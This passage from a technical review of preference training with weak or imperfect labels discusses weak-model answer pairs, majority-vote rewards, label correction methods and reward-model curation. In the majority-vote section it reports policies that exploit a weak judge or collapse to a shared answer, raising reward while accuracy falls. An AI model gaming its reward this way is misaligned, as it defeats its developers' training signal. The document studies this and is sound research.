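| Tülu 3 data, scored by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

Qwen 2.5 3B scores 57.5 on these benchmarks, about the same as the model before preference training. More than a third of the total gain from training on its answers was on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares responses. Scores on the other ten benchmarks also rose, by about 4.3 points on average with either the Qwen 2.5 3B pairs or the Tülu 3 data.

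GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the Qwen 3B pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels for the same pairs gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size rule. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so the 19.5% disagreement doesn't measure how often the size rule mislabels a pair. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators only about 65% of the time.

They also trained on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. The gains grew as the gap between the two models' average ratings widened to about 0.55, then leveled off. Improving the chosen answers also added little once they came from a model about as good as the one being trained.

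Training made the model worse with two pairings, in which the 72B model's answers were preferred to those of the 32B or 14B model. In both runs, the model became less likely to produce the chosen answers as well as the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suspect this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behavior.

### Why two weak teachers can help

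Geng and colleagues also proved a theorem about a much simpler model, a classifier that answers yes or no based on the sign of a weighted sum of features. One set of weights gives the correct answer every time. A student learns from two teachers with imperfect weights, and the more accurate teacher's answer is always labeled as the preferred one. When the teachers give the same answer, the student's weights don't change. On average, training moves the student's weights along the difference between the two teachers' weights, so any error the teachers share cancels out.

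Scale each model's weights to length 1 and split them into a part that points in the correct direction, of size $\alpha$, and an error $e$ at right angles to it. The subscripts $c$, $r$ and $0$ stand for the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student. Training improves the student, at least at first, if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\; e_0 \cdot (e_c - e_r)$$

The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student improves. The right side is large when the errors that don't cancel point in the same direction as the student's own error.

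For example, suppose there are three features and the correct weights are (1, 0, 0). The better teacher has weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) and is right about 70% of the time. The weaker teacher has weights (0.3, 0.8, 0.52) and is right about 60% of the time. Their difference is (0.3, 0, −0.52), so their shared error on the second feature cancels. A student with weights (0.8, 0.6, 0) is right 80% of the time and improves, even though both teachers put more weight on the second feature than it does. A student with weights (0.8, 0, −0.6) is equally accurate but gets worse, because moving away from the weaker teacher's positive weight on the third feature makes the student's own weight there more negative.

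With many features, two random errors are almost always nearly at right angles to each other, so the harmful case is rare. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 features and the same three accuracies, at least 90% of random teacher pairs would help. Training still has to stop in time, because the first student's weights in the example would eventually point along the difference between the teachers, which gives an accuracy of only 67%.

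The assumption of random errors is doubtful for language models because they learn from much of the same text and often from one another's output. The theorem shows that weak teachers can improve a stronger student, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

### What the label teaches besides quality

If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, any habit that distinguishes the two models also predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measure this for a feature $f$ that an answer either has or lacks, such as bullet points. If the chosen model's answers have it with probability $p_c$ and the rejected model's with probability $p_r$, a classifier that sees only this feature can guess the label with accuracy

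$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone predict 75% of the labels. More data from the same two models doesn't reduce this figure. The overall average can also hide a habit that is more common in one model on mathematics questions and in the other on programming questions.

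To test the effect, Curci and colleagues had pairs of models rewrite all the answers in the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, an open model, using one pair per dataset. The original data, with answers from many models and labels from an LLM judge, raised the model's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. The rewritten datasets lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Six other models also gained from the original data, but when trained on answers from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, three got worse and the other three gained little or nothing.

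These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the results of the judged data for a larger OLMo 2 model as well (55.0 against 54.8). The two teams trained different models on answers from different pairs, so the cause is uncertain. The original data in the newer study also differed in the source of both its answers and its labels. Curci and colleagues found that using more than two models, still with the size rule and no judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the models they trained. This suggests that relying on a single pair caused some of the loss.

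Length is one such habit. In the Qwen data of Geng and colleagues, the 3B model's answers averaged 709 tokens and the 1.5B model's 777. The 0.5B model's answers averaged 1,318, possibly because very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. The trained model may therefore have learned, in part, to avoid rambling.

A larger model can also be less safe than a smaller one. After training on the Qwen 3B pairs, the trained model's average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1. But Qwen 3B is itself easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B (57.6 versus 71.1), so Geng and colleagues suggest that choosing by size favored the wrong model here.

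*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the successor to OLMo 2, describes the use of this method in a released family of models. The models went through supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. For DPO, the developers paired chosen answers by Qwen3 32B with rejected answers by Qwen3 0.6B, and added pairs labeled by a GPT judge. According to Curci and colleagues, the two kinds of data were complementary. Both had a length bias, so the developers removed pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. The chosen answers came from a strong model, since Qwen3 32B outperforms Olmo 3's own 32B reasoning model. Olmo 3 is therefore evidence that model size can replace some of a judge's labels, but not that weak answers are enough.

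### When the judge is weak

A weak model can also act as the judge. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied training when both the example answers and the preference labels are unreliable. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, then had it answer new questions to produce the unreliable examples. They trained a second copy of the small model to compare two answers. After training a larger model on the unreliable examples, they ran several rounds of DPO, in which the larger model wrote pairs of answers and the small judge labeled them.

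The tasks were grade-school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. The small models had 2 or 7 billion parameters and the large ones 7 or 70 billion. In every setting, the large model became more accurate than the flawed examples it had learned from. DPO then added little or nothing and sometimes made the model worse, although it helped on the mathematics task when the labels were perfect.

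Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a dilemma over $\beta$, which controls how far DPO lets the policy move from its starting point. With unreliable labels, a small $\beta$ let the policy learn the judge's mistakes. A large $\beta$ prevented this, but it also kept the policy from changing enough to undo what it had learned from the flawed examples.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same judge to repair the example answers:

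1. Split the examples into two halves and train a model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the questions from the half it didn't see.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing one, and replace the existing answer if the judge prefers the new one. At most 15% of the examples change in each round.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model on the revised examples, and repeat.

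The method works because a model trained on flawed examples often gives better answers than the examples themselves. A wrong verdict by the judge spoils one example but doesn't directly push the policy toward an extreme. The method beat DPO in all four settings. The judge was necessary, because replacing examples at the same rate without comparing them made the model worse.

Ye and colleagues also tested the method with people under time pressure. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute to compare two answers. After two rounds, label refinement again did better than DPO. One worker described a random forest, a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest in nature, and another worker replaced this with the model's correct explanation. DPO with a small $\beta$ improved quickly and then leveled off, much as in the simulations with reliable labels,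 so the comparisons may still have been fairly easy.

Several differences could explain why DPO failed here but worked for Geng and colleagues:

- **The gap between answers.** Geng and colleagues took their answers from two models of different ability, which built a difference in quality into most pairs. Ye and colleagues drew both answers from the same model, so many pairs probably differed little, and the label depended entirely on a weak judge.
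- **The starting model.** Tülu 3 had already learned from human-written and GPT-4o answers. The models in the other study had learned from a small model's mistakes, and the judge was built on that same small model. Its errors may therefore have matched the student's, which is the harmful case in the theorem.
- **The number of rounds.** Geng and colleagues trained once on fixed pairs. Ye and colleagues repeatedly graded new answers from the current policy, which gave it more chances to exploit the judge.

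No one has tested these explanations separately. A direct test would be to take a student that had learned from flawed examples and train it on pairs from two sizes of model.

### Majority votes as preference labels

A model can also label its own answers by voting. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled eight answers to each question, counted how often each final result appeared, and paired an answer that had the most common result with one that had the least common. In the earlier path example, the method would prefer the length 8, which got three of the six votes, to the length 10, which got one, although both are wrong.

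The loss combines DPO with supervised training on the chosen answer. Each pair's weight is the difference between its two vote counts divided by the number of attempts, so the path pair's weight is (3 − 1)/6, or one third. Prasad and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for two rounds on questions without answers and additional questions generated by a model. The table shows percent accuracy on grade-school (GSM8K) and competition (MATH) problems.

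| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.2 | 14.5 |
| Reward model | 50.1 | 18.1 |
| Majority answers, supervised training only | 56.7 | 17.0 |
| Most common over least common answer | 63.9 | 19.7 |
| Answer key | 64.3 | 20.3 |

Training on majority-vote labels came within a point of training on the answer key on both tests. One likely reason is that an answer's share of the vote correlated strongly with its accuracy (about 0.8). Weighting the preference pairs added 1.0 to 2.5 points over equal weights.

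The method can use fewer of the questions when they are hard. Only about a quarter of the MATH questions had a clear majority answer, so the researchers relied more on made-up questions. They also varied the share of the vote the leading answer needed. In the next table, the accuracy gap is the share of chosen answers that are correct minus the share of rejected answers that are correct. All results are for MATH after one round.

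| Minimum vote share | Pairs | Accuracy gap | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.4% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.3% |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.4% |
| 70% | 700 | 68 points | 14.8% |

Filtering for cleaner labels helped until too few pairs remained. Like Yao and colleagues, the researchers used questions with known answers to choose settings such as the threshold and the best checkpoint.

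The model also became more consistent with each round, so it was harder to find a less common answer to reject. After the second round, a majority vote over eight of the trained model's answers was slightly less accurate than after the first, though single answers had improved. A third round brought little further improvement.

### Majority votes as rewards

*TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea without pairs. It samples 64 answers to each question and rewards those that match the most common answer. It trains the model with GRPO on the test questions themselves, without the correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. On graduate-level science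 questions, the changes were smaller, ranging from −1.4 to +4.9 points.

At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was correct on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose a model answers a question 20 times, giving the same wrong answer three times, the correct answer once, and 16 different wrong answers. The majority label is wrong, but the 16 other wrong answers don't match it, so they correctly receive no reward. Only four rewards are wrong (three for the repeated wrong answer and one for the correct answer), so 80% are right. In the AIME experiment, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the model's initial answers, so most wrong answers didn't match the label and correctly received no reward.

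When the majority is wrong, no correct answer earns a reward, but some wrong answers do, so training favors the popular mistake over the correct answer even when most rewards are right. Youden's index $J$, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, is negative on such a question. In the example, it is 0 − 3/19, or about −0.16. On questions where the majority is correct, $J$ is 1. The policy's overall accuracy can improve only if what it learns from those questions outweighs the damage on the others, or if training helps in some other way.

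One such benefit is learning to finish an answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 questions right, compared with 36.3% at medium difficulty. Its answers to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. Rambling probably caused much of the initial failure, and even a poor label could discourage it. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500. The Llama results are therefore better evidence that the votes themselves helped.

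### How agreement turns into collapse

A majority vote can be wrong by chance or because the model gives a wrong answer more often than the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and scattered other wrong answers the rest of the time. In a sample of 8, the popular wrong answer gets more votes than the correct one about 29% of the time. In a sample of 64, this falls to about 15%. But if the model gives the popular wrong answer more often than the correct one, larger samples make the wrong label more likely.

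*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority label discards useful information. For example, a 33 to 31 vote produces the same label as a 64 to 0 vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses DPO with answers generated during training and argues that protection against wrong labels should depend on how reliable the vote is for each question.

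Training then strengthens whichever answer won the vote. Suppose a wrong answer starts at 30%, the correct one at 20% and all others together at 50%. If the wrong answer earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.5$ puts the wrong answer at 76% and the correct one at 7%. The average reward rises from 0.30 to 0.76, just as it would if the majority had been right, and the next vote is much more one-sided. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer gains votes each round. The scattered mistakes that kept reward accuracy high early on also disappear.

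The majority-vote run described earlier, in which rewards rose while becoming less accurate, comes from *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), by He and colleagues. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, every reward that He and colleagues derived from the model itself led to collapse on large training sets, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. The majority-vote reward measures only agreement, so a policy could get the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), another study in the survey, the accuracy of the policy's answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

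He and colleagues found that small datasets prevented collapse, which may explain why Zuo and colleagues could train for many passes on a few test questions. They also found that wrong majority votes could still improve reasoning, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on a correct label.

Training on majority votes can damage a model well before its accuracy falls. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Lin and colleagues (2026) of three models trained this way. Average accuracy stayed level or rose, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. The average can hold up despite these losses because the models answered other problems correctly more often.

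Even an imperfect outside check can break the cycle. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses a tool to check answers and gives more weight in the vote to those that pass. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25% to 39% of the answers that passed were correct, yet the method beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the answers that failed the check made results worse. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses a stricter check, testing the majority answer with a formal proof in the programming language Lean. One model trained this way averaged 35.4% over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.6% when trained with the answer key.

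## Correcting silver labels with a few trusted ones

Developers with some gold labels can use them to correct a much larger set of silver ones. The silver labels cover all the pairs, and the gold labels show how the grader's mistakes distort training. Robust DPO needs only a flip rate, but it can't reverse a preference that the grader usually gets wrong. Gold labels can correct such a preference because they show which answers the grader wrongly favors.

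### The gold-minus-silver correction

Suppose a developer has $N$ pairs with silver labels and adds gold labels to $n$ of them, chosen at random. Write $\ell(\hat z_i)$ for the DPO loss on pair $i$ with its silver label and $\ell(z_i)$ for the loss with its gold label. The aim is to minimize the average gold loss, which equals the average silver loss plus the average difference between the two:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(z)] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(\hat z)] + \mathbb{E}[\ell(z) - \ell(\hat z)]$$

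All $N$ pairs can be used to estimate the first term, and the $n$ gold pairs to estimate the second:

$$\hat L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \ell(\hat z_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{gold pairs}} \big[\ell(z_i) - \ell(\hat z_i)\big]$$

Since the gold pairs are a random sample, this loss is correct on average, no matter how bad the silver labels are. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. The next section explains how it can also correct test scores.

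In the earlier example of a grader biased toward long answers, the correct answer is the shorter one in 30% of pairs, and the grader mislabels 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Suppose one policy always gives the longer answer a 90% preference, and another always gives the correct answer a 90% preference. For either policy, the loss on a pair is 0.105 if the policy agrees with the label and 2.303 if it disagrees.

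| Policy | Silver loss | Gold minus silver | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the longer answer | 0.31 | +0.45 | 0.76 |
| Prefers the correct answer | 0.71 | −0.60 | 0.11 |

With silver labels alone, training would favor the policy that prefers long answers. The correction reverses this.

A loss that is correct on average can still be imprecise. With 500 gold pairs and a very large silver set, the corrected loss of the first policy has a standard error of about 0.047. Averaging the gold loss over the same 500 pairs, without the silver labels, gives a standard error of 0.045, so the silver labels don't make this estimate more precise. If the grader instead made random errors on only 5% of pairs, the variance would be about a quarter of what gold labels alone give, as if the developer had four times as many gold pairs.

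### When the correction fails

The correction can fail if the gold pairs aren't representative. Suppose the developer in the example collects gold labels only on pairs where the correct answer is longer. The grader is usually right on those, so the correction is just −0.11 for both policies. The policy that prefers long answers still has the lower loss (0.20 against 0.60).

This can easily happen when developers choose gold pairs for another purpose. In *D2PO*, Singhal and colleagues usually requested gold labels for pairs of answers that their scoring model rated most similarly. That is a sensible way to improve a scoring model, but those pairs would give a misleading estimate of the average error unless the developer reweighted them.

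With too few gold pairs, the correction is noisy, and training may overfit the small sample. Errors in the gold labels are a separate problem, because the correction assumes the grader is wrong whenever it disagrees with a gold label. If the people who supply the gold labels also favor long answers, the policy learns to favor them too.

The gold pairs also need to be new to the grader. A grader that has memorized their labels will agree with all of them, so the correction will be zero even if the grader makes many mistakes elsewhere.

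### DeDPO

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied the correction to image generators in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* and called the method DeDPO. They used a version of DPO that compares how well a model removes noise from the two images in a pair.

In practice, the correction changes the labels on the gold pairs. Let a label be 1 if the first image wins and 0 if the second wins. A pair without a gold label keeps its silver label $\hat z$, while a gold pair gets the target

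$$\hat z + \frac{N}{n}\,(z - \hat z)$$

If a quarter of the pairs have gold labels, $N/n$ is 4, so a pair with a silver label of 0 and a gold label of 1 has a target of 4. The model could lower its loss on that pair indefinitely by becoming more confident, and only the other pairs limit its confidence. Pham and colleagues filled half of each training batch with gold pairs, which reduced the multiplier to 2 but made each gold pair appear more often.

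They describe the loss as doubly robust. Apart from an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, the bound on the model's error depends on the product of the silver labeler's error and the error in the assumed probability that a pair gets a gold label. Developers who choose gold pairs at random know this probability, so the product is zero however inaccurate the silver labels are. But the constant in the bound grows as the share of gold pairs falls, so silver pairs are still less useful than gold ones.

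#### Results on images

For the main experiment, Pham and colleagues took 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of choices made by users of an image-generation website. They kept the human labels on 1,250 pairs and had Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, label the other 3,750. The model agreed with the human labels about 83% of the time and tended to undervalue photorealism. The table gives the results on PickScore, an automatic measure trained on human choices.

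| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 silver, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 silver, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

The corrected mixture did about as well as four times as many human labels. Its gains over the uncorrected mixture shrank to 0.02 and 0.03 on a second dataset, where the silver labels were about 93% accurate. Pham and colleagues had used PickScore to choose the 5,000 pairs. When they chose pairs at random instead, the gain for Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.20 to 0.06, though the corrected model still did clearly better on a different automatic measure.

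About 20 people also compared images without knowing which model had made them. Leaving out ties, they preferred the corrected model to the uncorrected one 54.1% of the time (95% interval 50.4% to 57.7%). They preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to the corrected one 54.0% of the time, so by this measure the correction closed only part of the gap.

Pham and colleagues also replaced the silver labels with worse ones. The corrected loss did better than the uncorrected one when the labels came from several weaker labelers, when they had a planted bias toward animated images, and when some were flipped at random. But with half the silver labels flipped at random, the corrected model scored 21.65, lower than the 21.76 from using the 1,250 human labels alone. This fits their warning that the correction can add variance and may do harm in a finite sample.

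The correction helped least when the image model labeled pairs for its own training, raising the score from 21.79 to 21.84. Pham and colleagues attribute this to using the same gold labels both to train the labeler and to correct it.

### A statistical framework for language models

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, developed a similar correction for language models, debiased DPO (DDPO). It allows the gold pairs to come from an older dataset whose answers a different model wrote. Each gold pair's contribution to the correction gets the weight

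$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{silver}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{gold}}(y_1 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{silver}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{gold}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{silver}}$ and $\pi_{\text{gold}}$ are the models that wrote the answers in the silver and gold sets. Answers that are rare in the gold set but common in the silver set therefore count for more. These weights can become extreme with long answers. If the two models' probabilities differ by just 1% per token, always in the same direction, a pair of 200-token answers gets a weight of about 54. The formula also doesn't adjust for differences between the questions in the two sets.

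The main theorem limits how much reward the trained policy loses compared with the best one. The loss is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\beta c}\left[\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\|\hat w - w\|\right]$$

where $N$ and $n$ are the numbers of silver and gold pairs, $v$ measures how flexible the policy is, and $\nu$ is the rate at which the two kinds of label disagree. The last term comes from errors in the estimated weights $\hat w$, and it disappears if the weights are known. The middle term shows why accurate silver labels help. If $\nu$ is 20%, 1,000 gold pairs reduce this term as much as 5,000 would without the factor $\nu$.

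The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that some policy in the class being trained can represent the true reward, and that this class isn't too flexible. It also assumes that the reference model gives every answer a probability of at least $c$. Long answers have extremely low probabilities, so $1/c$ is enormous for real language models. The bound can therefore show which factors matter, but it can't be used to calculate how many labels to buy.

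Xia and colleagues also propose debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), which estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the reference model's. It doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption, and errors in the weights matter only to the extent that the silver labels are also wrong. But the policy has to write new answers throughout training, which makes the method slower.

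#### Tests with random and natural errors

Most of the tests used random errors, despite the paper's focus on biased feedback. Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random and then restored the correct label on 20% of the pairs, leaving about 32% of the labels wrong in the uncorrected mixture. In another test, Qwen3-1.7B supplied the silver labels and the much larger Qwen3-30B supplied the gold ones. The two agreed on 62% of pairs. The table shows the percentage of the trained policy's answers that beat a comparison answer.

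| Task | Uncorrected mixture | DDPO | All gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, random flips | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, labels from Qwen3-1.7B | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

DDPO recovered most of the loss from random flips and somewhat more than half of the loss from natural errors. In the test with natural errors, the model that supplied the gold labels also judged the results, which may have favored the policies that learned most from its labels.

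Xia and colleagues didn't train on the 20% of gold labels alone, so we can't tell how much the silver labels contributed. They also didn't compare their method with robust DPO, which was designed for randomly flipped labels.

DIPO improved results less in its test with natural errors, where the two labelers agreed on 78% of pairs. It won 79.0% of comparisons on summaries, against 77.6% without the correction. When answers were sampled more randomly, it won 67.8%, but a simpler method without the correction won 74.6%.

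### Small annotators trained on human labels

Another way to use a small gold set is to train a grader on it. Tao and Li (*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, 2025) did this with OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter language model. They trained it on part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, and used it to label the remaining pairs. They then trained larger models on either those labels or the human labels for the same pairs. The table gives the average score of OPT-1.3B's answers, according to a large reward model.

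| Share of data used to train the annotator | Annotator's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 4.31 | 4.37 |
| 1/8 | 4.72 | 4.74 |
| 1/4 | 4.78 | 4.69 |
| 1/2 | 4.84 | 4.63 |

The two kinds of label worked about equally well, although the annotator agreed with the human labels only 60.6% of the time. Small differences in the table may mean little. When the annotator used less of the data, more pairs were left for training on human labels, yet the score for that training fell from 4.63 to 4.37.

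One explanation is that the human labels were often wrong too. When the annotator and the human labels disagreed, the reward model agreed with the annotator 44.3% of the time. If the reward model was right on these pairs, the human label was wrong on at least 17% of all pairs, and the annotator's on at least 22%. But the reward model also makes mistakes, and many of these pairs were close. The gold-minus-silver correction would treat the human label as correct in every disagreement, including any where the annotator was right.

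Tao and Li also trained only on the pairs where the annotator contradicted the human labels. The score still rose by 1.79 points over the original model, compared with 2.61 when they used all the annotator's labels. The procedure began with supervised training on the chosen answers, which alone could have taught the model to write acceptable replies, so the gain doesn't show that reversed preferences are useful.

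#### Weighting by confidence

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, kept this set-up but trained the annotator as a reward model and gave more weight to the pairs it was sure about. If it gives the chosen answer a score of $s_w$ and the rejected one a score of $s_l$, the weight on that pair's loss is

$$C = 2\,\big[\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 0.5\big]$$

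A gap of 0.2 gives a weight of about 0.1, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.9. The annotators were OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on 30% of the human labels. Their labels matched held-out human labels about 65% of the time on average, compared with 55% when Afzali and colleagues trained the same models with Tao and Li's method.

Afzali and colleagues then compared confidence weighting with ordinary DPO on all the human labels. They measured how often a reward model scored a policy's answer above one from the supervised model that DPO had started from. With OPT-1.3B, the average win rate over four datasets was 68.8% for confidence weighting and 66.4% for ordinary DPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 70.6% and 65.1%. In a test with only 20% of the human labels, or about 34,000, the win rates were 70.3% and 69.7%.

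These figures don't establish that the small annotators' labels are better than human ones. Afzali and colleagues ran each setting once, so a gap of 0.6 points could easily be chance. The supervised starting points also differed, because one was trained on answers the annotator chose and the other on answers people chose. If each policy was compared with its own starting point, a weaker starting point would have made a high score easier to reach.

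Weighting worked better than keeping only the most confident 30% of pairs (an average of 72.3% against 68.5% over six settings). Neither weighting nor a threshold can correct an annotator that is confidently wrong, and Afzali and colleagues didn't test weighting with deliberately added errors of that kind.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used gold labels on a much larger scale to build reward models. Afzali and colleagues used one of these models to score their policies on conversations. The Skywork AI team collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. They used gold labels to guide language models in relabeling the data, rather than to correct the loss.

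The first stage started with 80,000 pairs and grew to just under a million over eight rounds. Each round worked as follows:

1. People checked some of the pairs, using search engines and language models where helpful but making the final decision themselves. These became the gold labels.
2. The team trained a reward model on silver labels from language models and tested it on the gold pairs.
3. For each gold pair, they retrieved similar unchecked pairs. They took eight if the reward model had ranked the gold pair wrongly and fewer if it had ranked it correctly with confidence. A correct ranking with 60% confidence led to four new pairs, and one with 90% confidence led to one.
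4. Several language models labeled the new pairs by vote. Their prompts included up to eight similar gold pairs as examples.

In the second stage, the team used the best reward model to check tens of millions of further pairs. They kept a pair if the model's prediction matched its existing label. Otherwise, language models judged the pair, again with gold examples in the prompt. The team also trained a separate reward model on gold labels alone. About 5 million pairs qualified because their labels matched the predictions of this model and of either the language models or the best reward model.

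#### What the curation added

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the pipeline only in its first round because repeating the whole process was impractical. Adding pairs that language models had filtered without gold examples raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points. Including gold examples in the prompt raised the score by another 0.9 points. Human checking helped most, raising the score 2.3 points above the starting model's.

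The quality of the human work also mattered. In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score rose to 72.1 when they also had a description of what a good answer should contain, and to 74.2 when they could use search engines and other tools as well.

The team also relabeled the gold pairs by different methods and measured agreement with the original gold labels, in percent.

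| Method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75 | 63 |
| People without language-model tools | 81 | 76 |
| Language models with human curation | 87 | 77 |
| The same, with retrieved gold examples | 93 | 84 |

People using language-model tools produced the gold labels, so the comparison favors methods that resemble that process. Even so, people without the tools disagreed with them on 19% of objective questions, which shows how much a "gold" label can depend on the annotator's resources.

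More data helped only after curation. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve on the starting model, but 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The final 8B model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the 70B model averaged 73.8. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the 8B model's average to 88.6, so many of the original labels were probably wrong.

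Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per label. This implies a total of roughly 80,000 to 120,000 human labels, less than 0.5% of the final dataset. Liu and colleagues got unsatisfactory results from fully automatic curation, but they couldn't afford to run the newest reasoning models at that scale.

### How much gold each method used

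The studies used different models and measures, so the table can't rank the methods.

| Study | Gold labels | Errors tested | Compared with all gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | 1,250 of 5,000 in the main test, and as few as 100 | Natural errors, a planted style bias and random flips | Similar automatic scores, but human raters slightly preferred all gold |
| Xia and colleagues (DDPO) | 20% | Mostly random flips, plus one weak judge | 1 to 5 points lower |
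| Tao and Li | 6,250 to 50,000 of 100,000 | The small annotator's own errors | About equal |
| Afzali and colleagues | 20% to 30% | The small annotators' own errors | Slightly to moderately higher |
| Liu and colleagues | Roughly 80,000 to 120,000 for 26 million pairs | Natural errors in public datasets | Not tested |

Only Pham and colleagues planted a bias that depended on the content of the answers, and they used images. For language models, the evidence on such errors comes from natural graders, whose biases the researchers didn't control. A useful test would repeat Cho and colleagues' experiment with labels flipped according to length and add a small random sample of gold labels.

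A developer could also combine two of these approaches by training a small annotator on half of the gold labels and using the other half to correct its mistakes. This would avoid using the same gold labels twice, which weakened DeDPO when the image model labeled its own training data.

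## Using silver labels to evaluate

Errors in a test set's labels distort the scores of every system tested on it. The distortion depends on how often the labels are wrong and on whether the system makes the same mistakes.

### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose a grader picks the better of two answers, and a silver label marks one of them as better. Let $a$ be the share of pairs on which the grader is truly right, and $s$ the share on which the label is right. With only two options, the grader agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

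$$\text{agreement} = as + (1-a)(1-s)$$

A grader that is 80% accurate, tested on labels that are 85% accurate, scores $0.68 + 0.03 = 71\%$. Even a perfect grader would score only 85%. Solving for $a$ gives

$$a = \frac{\text{agreement} + s - 1}{2s - 1}$$

which turns the 71% back into $0.56/0.70 = 80\%$.

The formula shows how uncertain some published accuracy figures are. In the study by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o's best labels matched the proxy scores on 70.9% of wrong-over-wrong pairs. If ties are ignored, GPT-4o's true accuracy would be 76% if the proxies ordered 90% of those pairs correctly, and 85% if they ordered 80% correctly. Nobody has measured how accurate the proxies are on those pairs, and their errors may not be independent of GPT-4o's.

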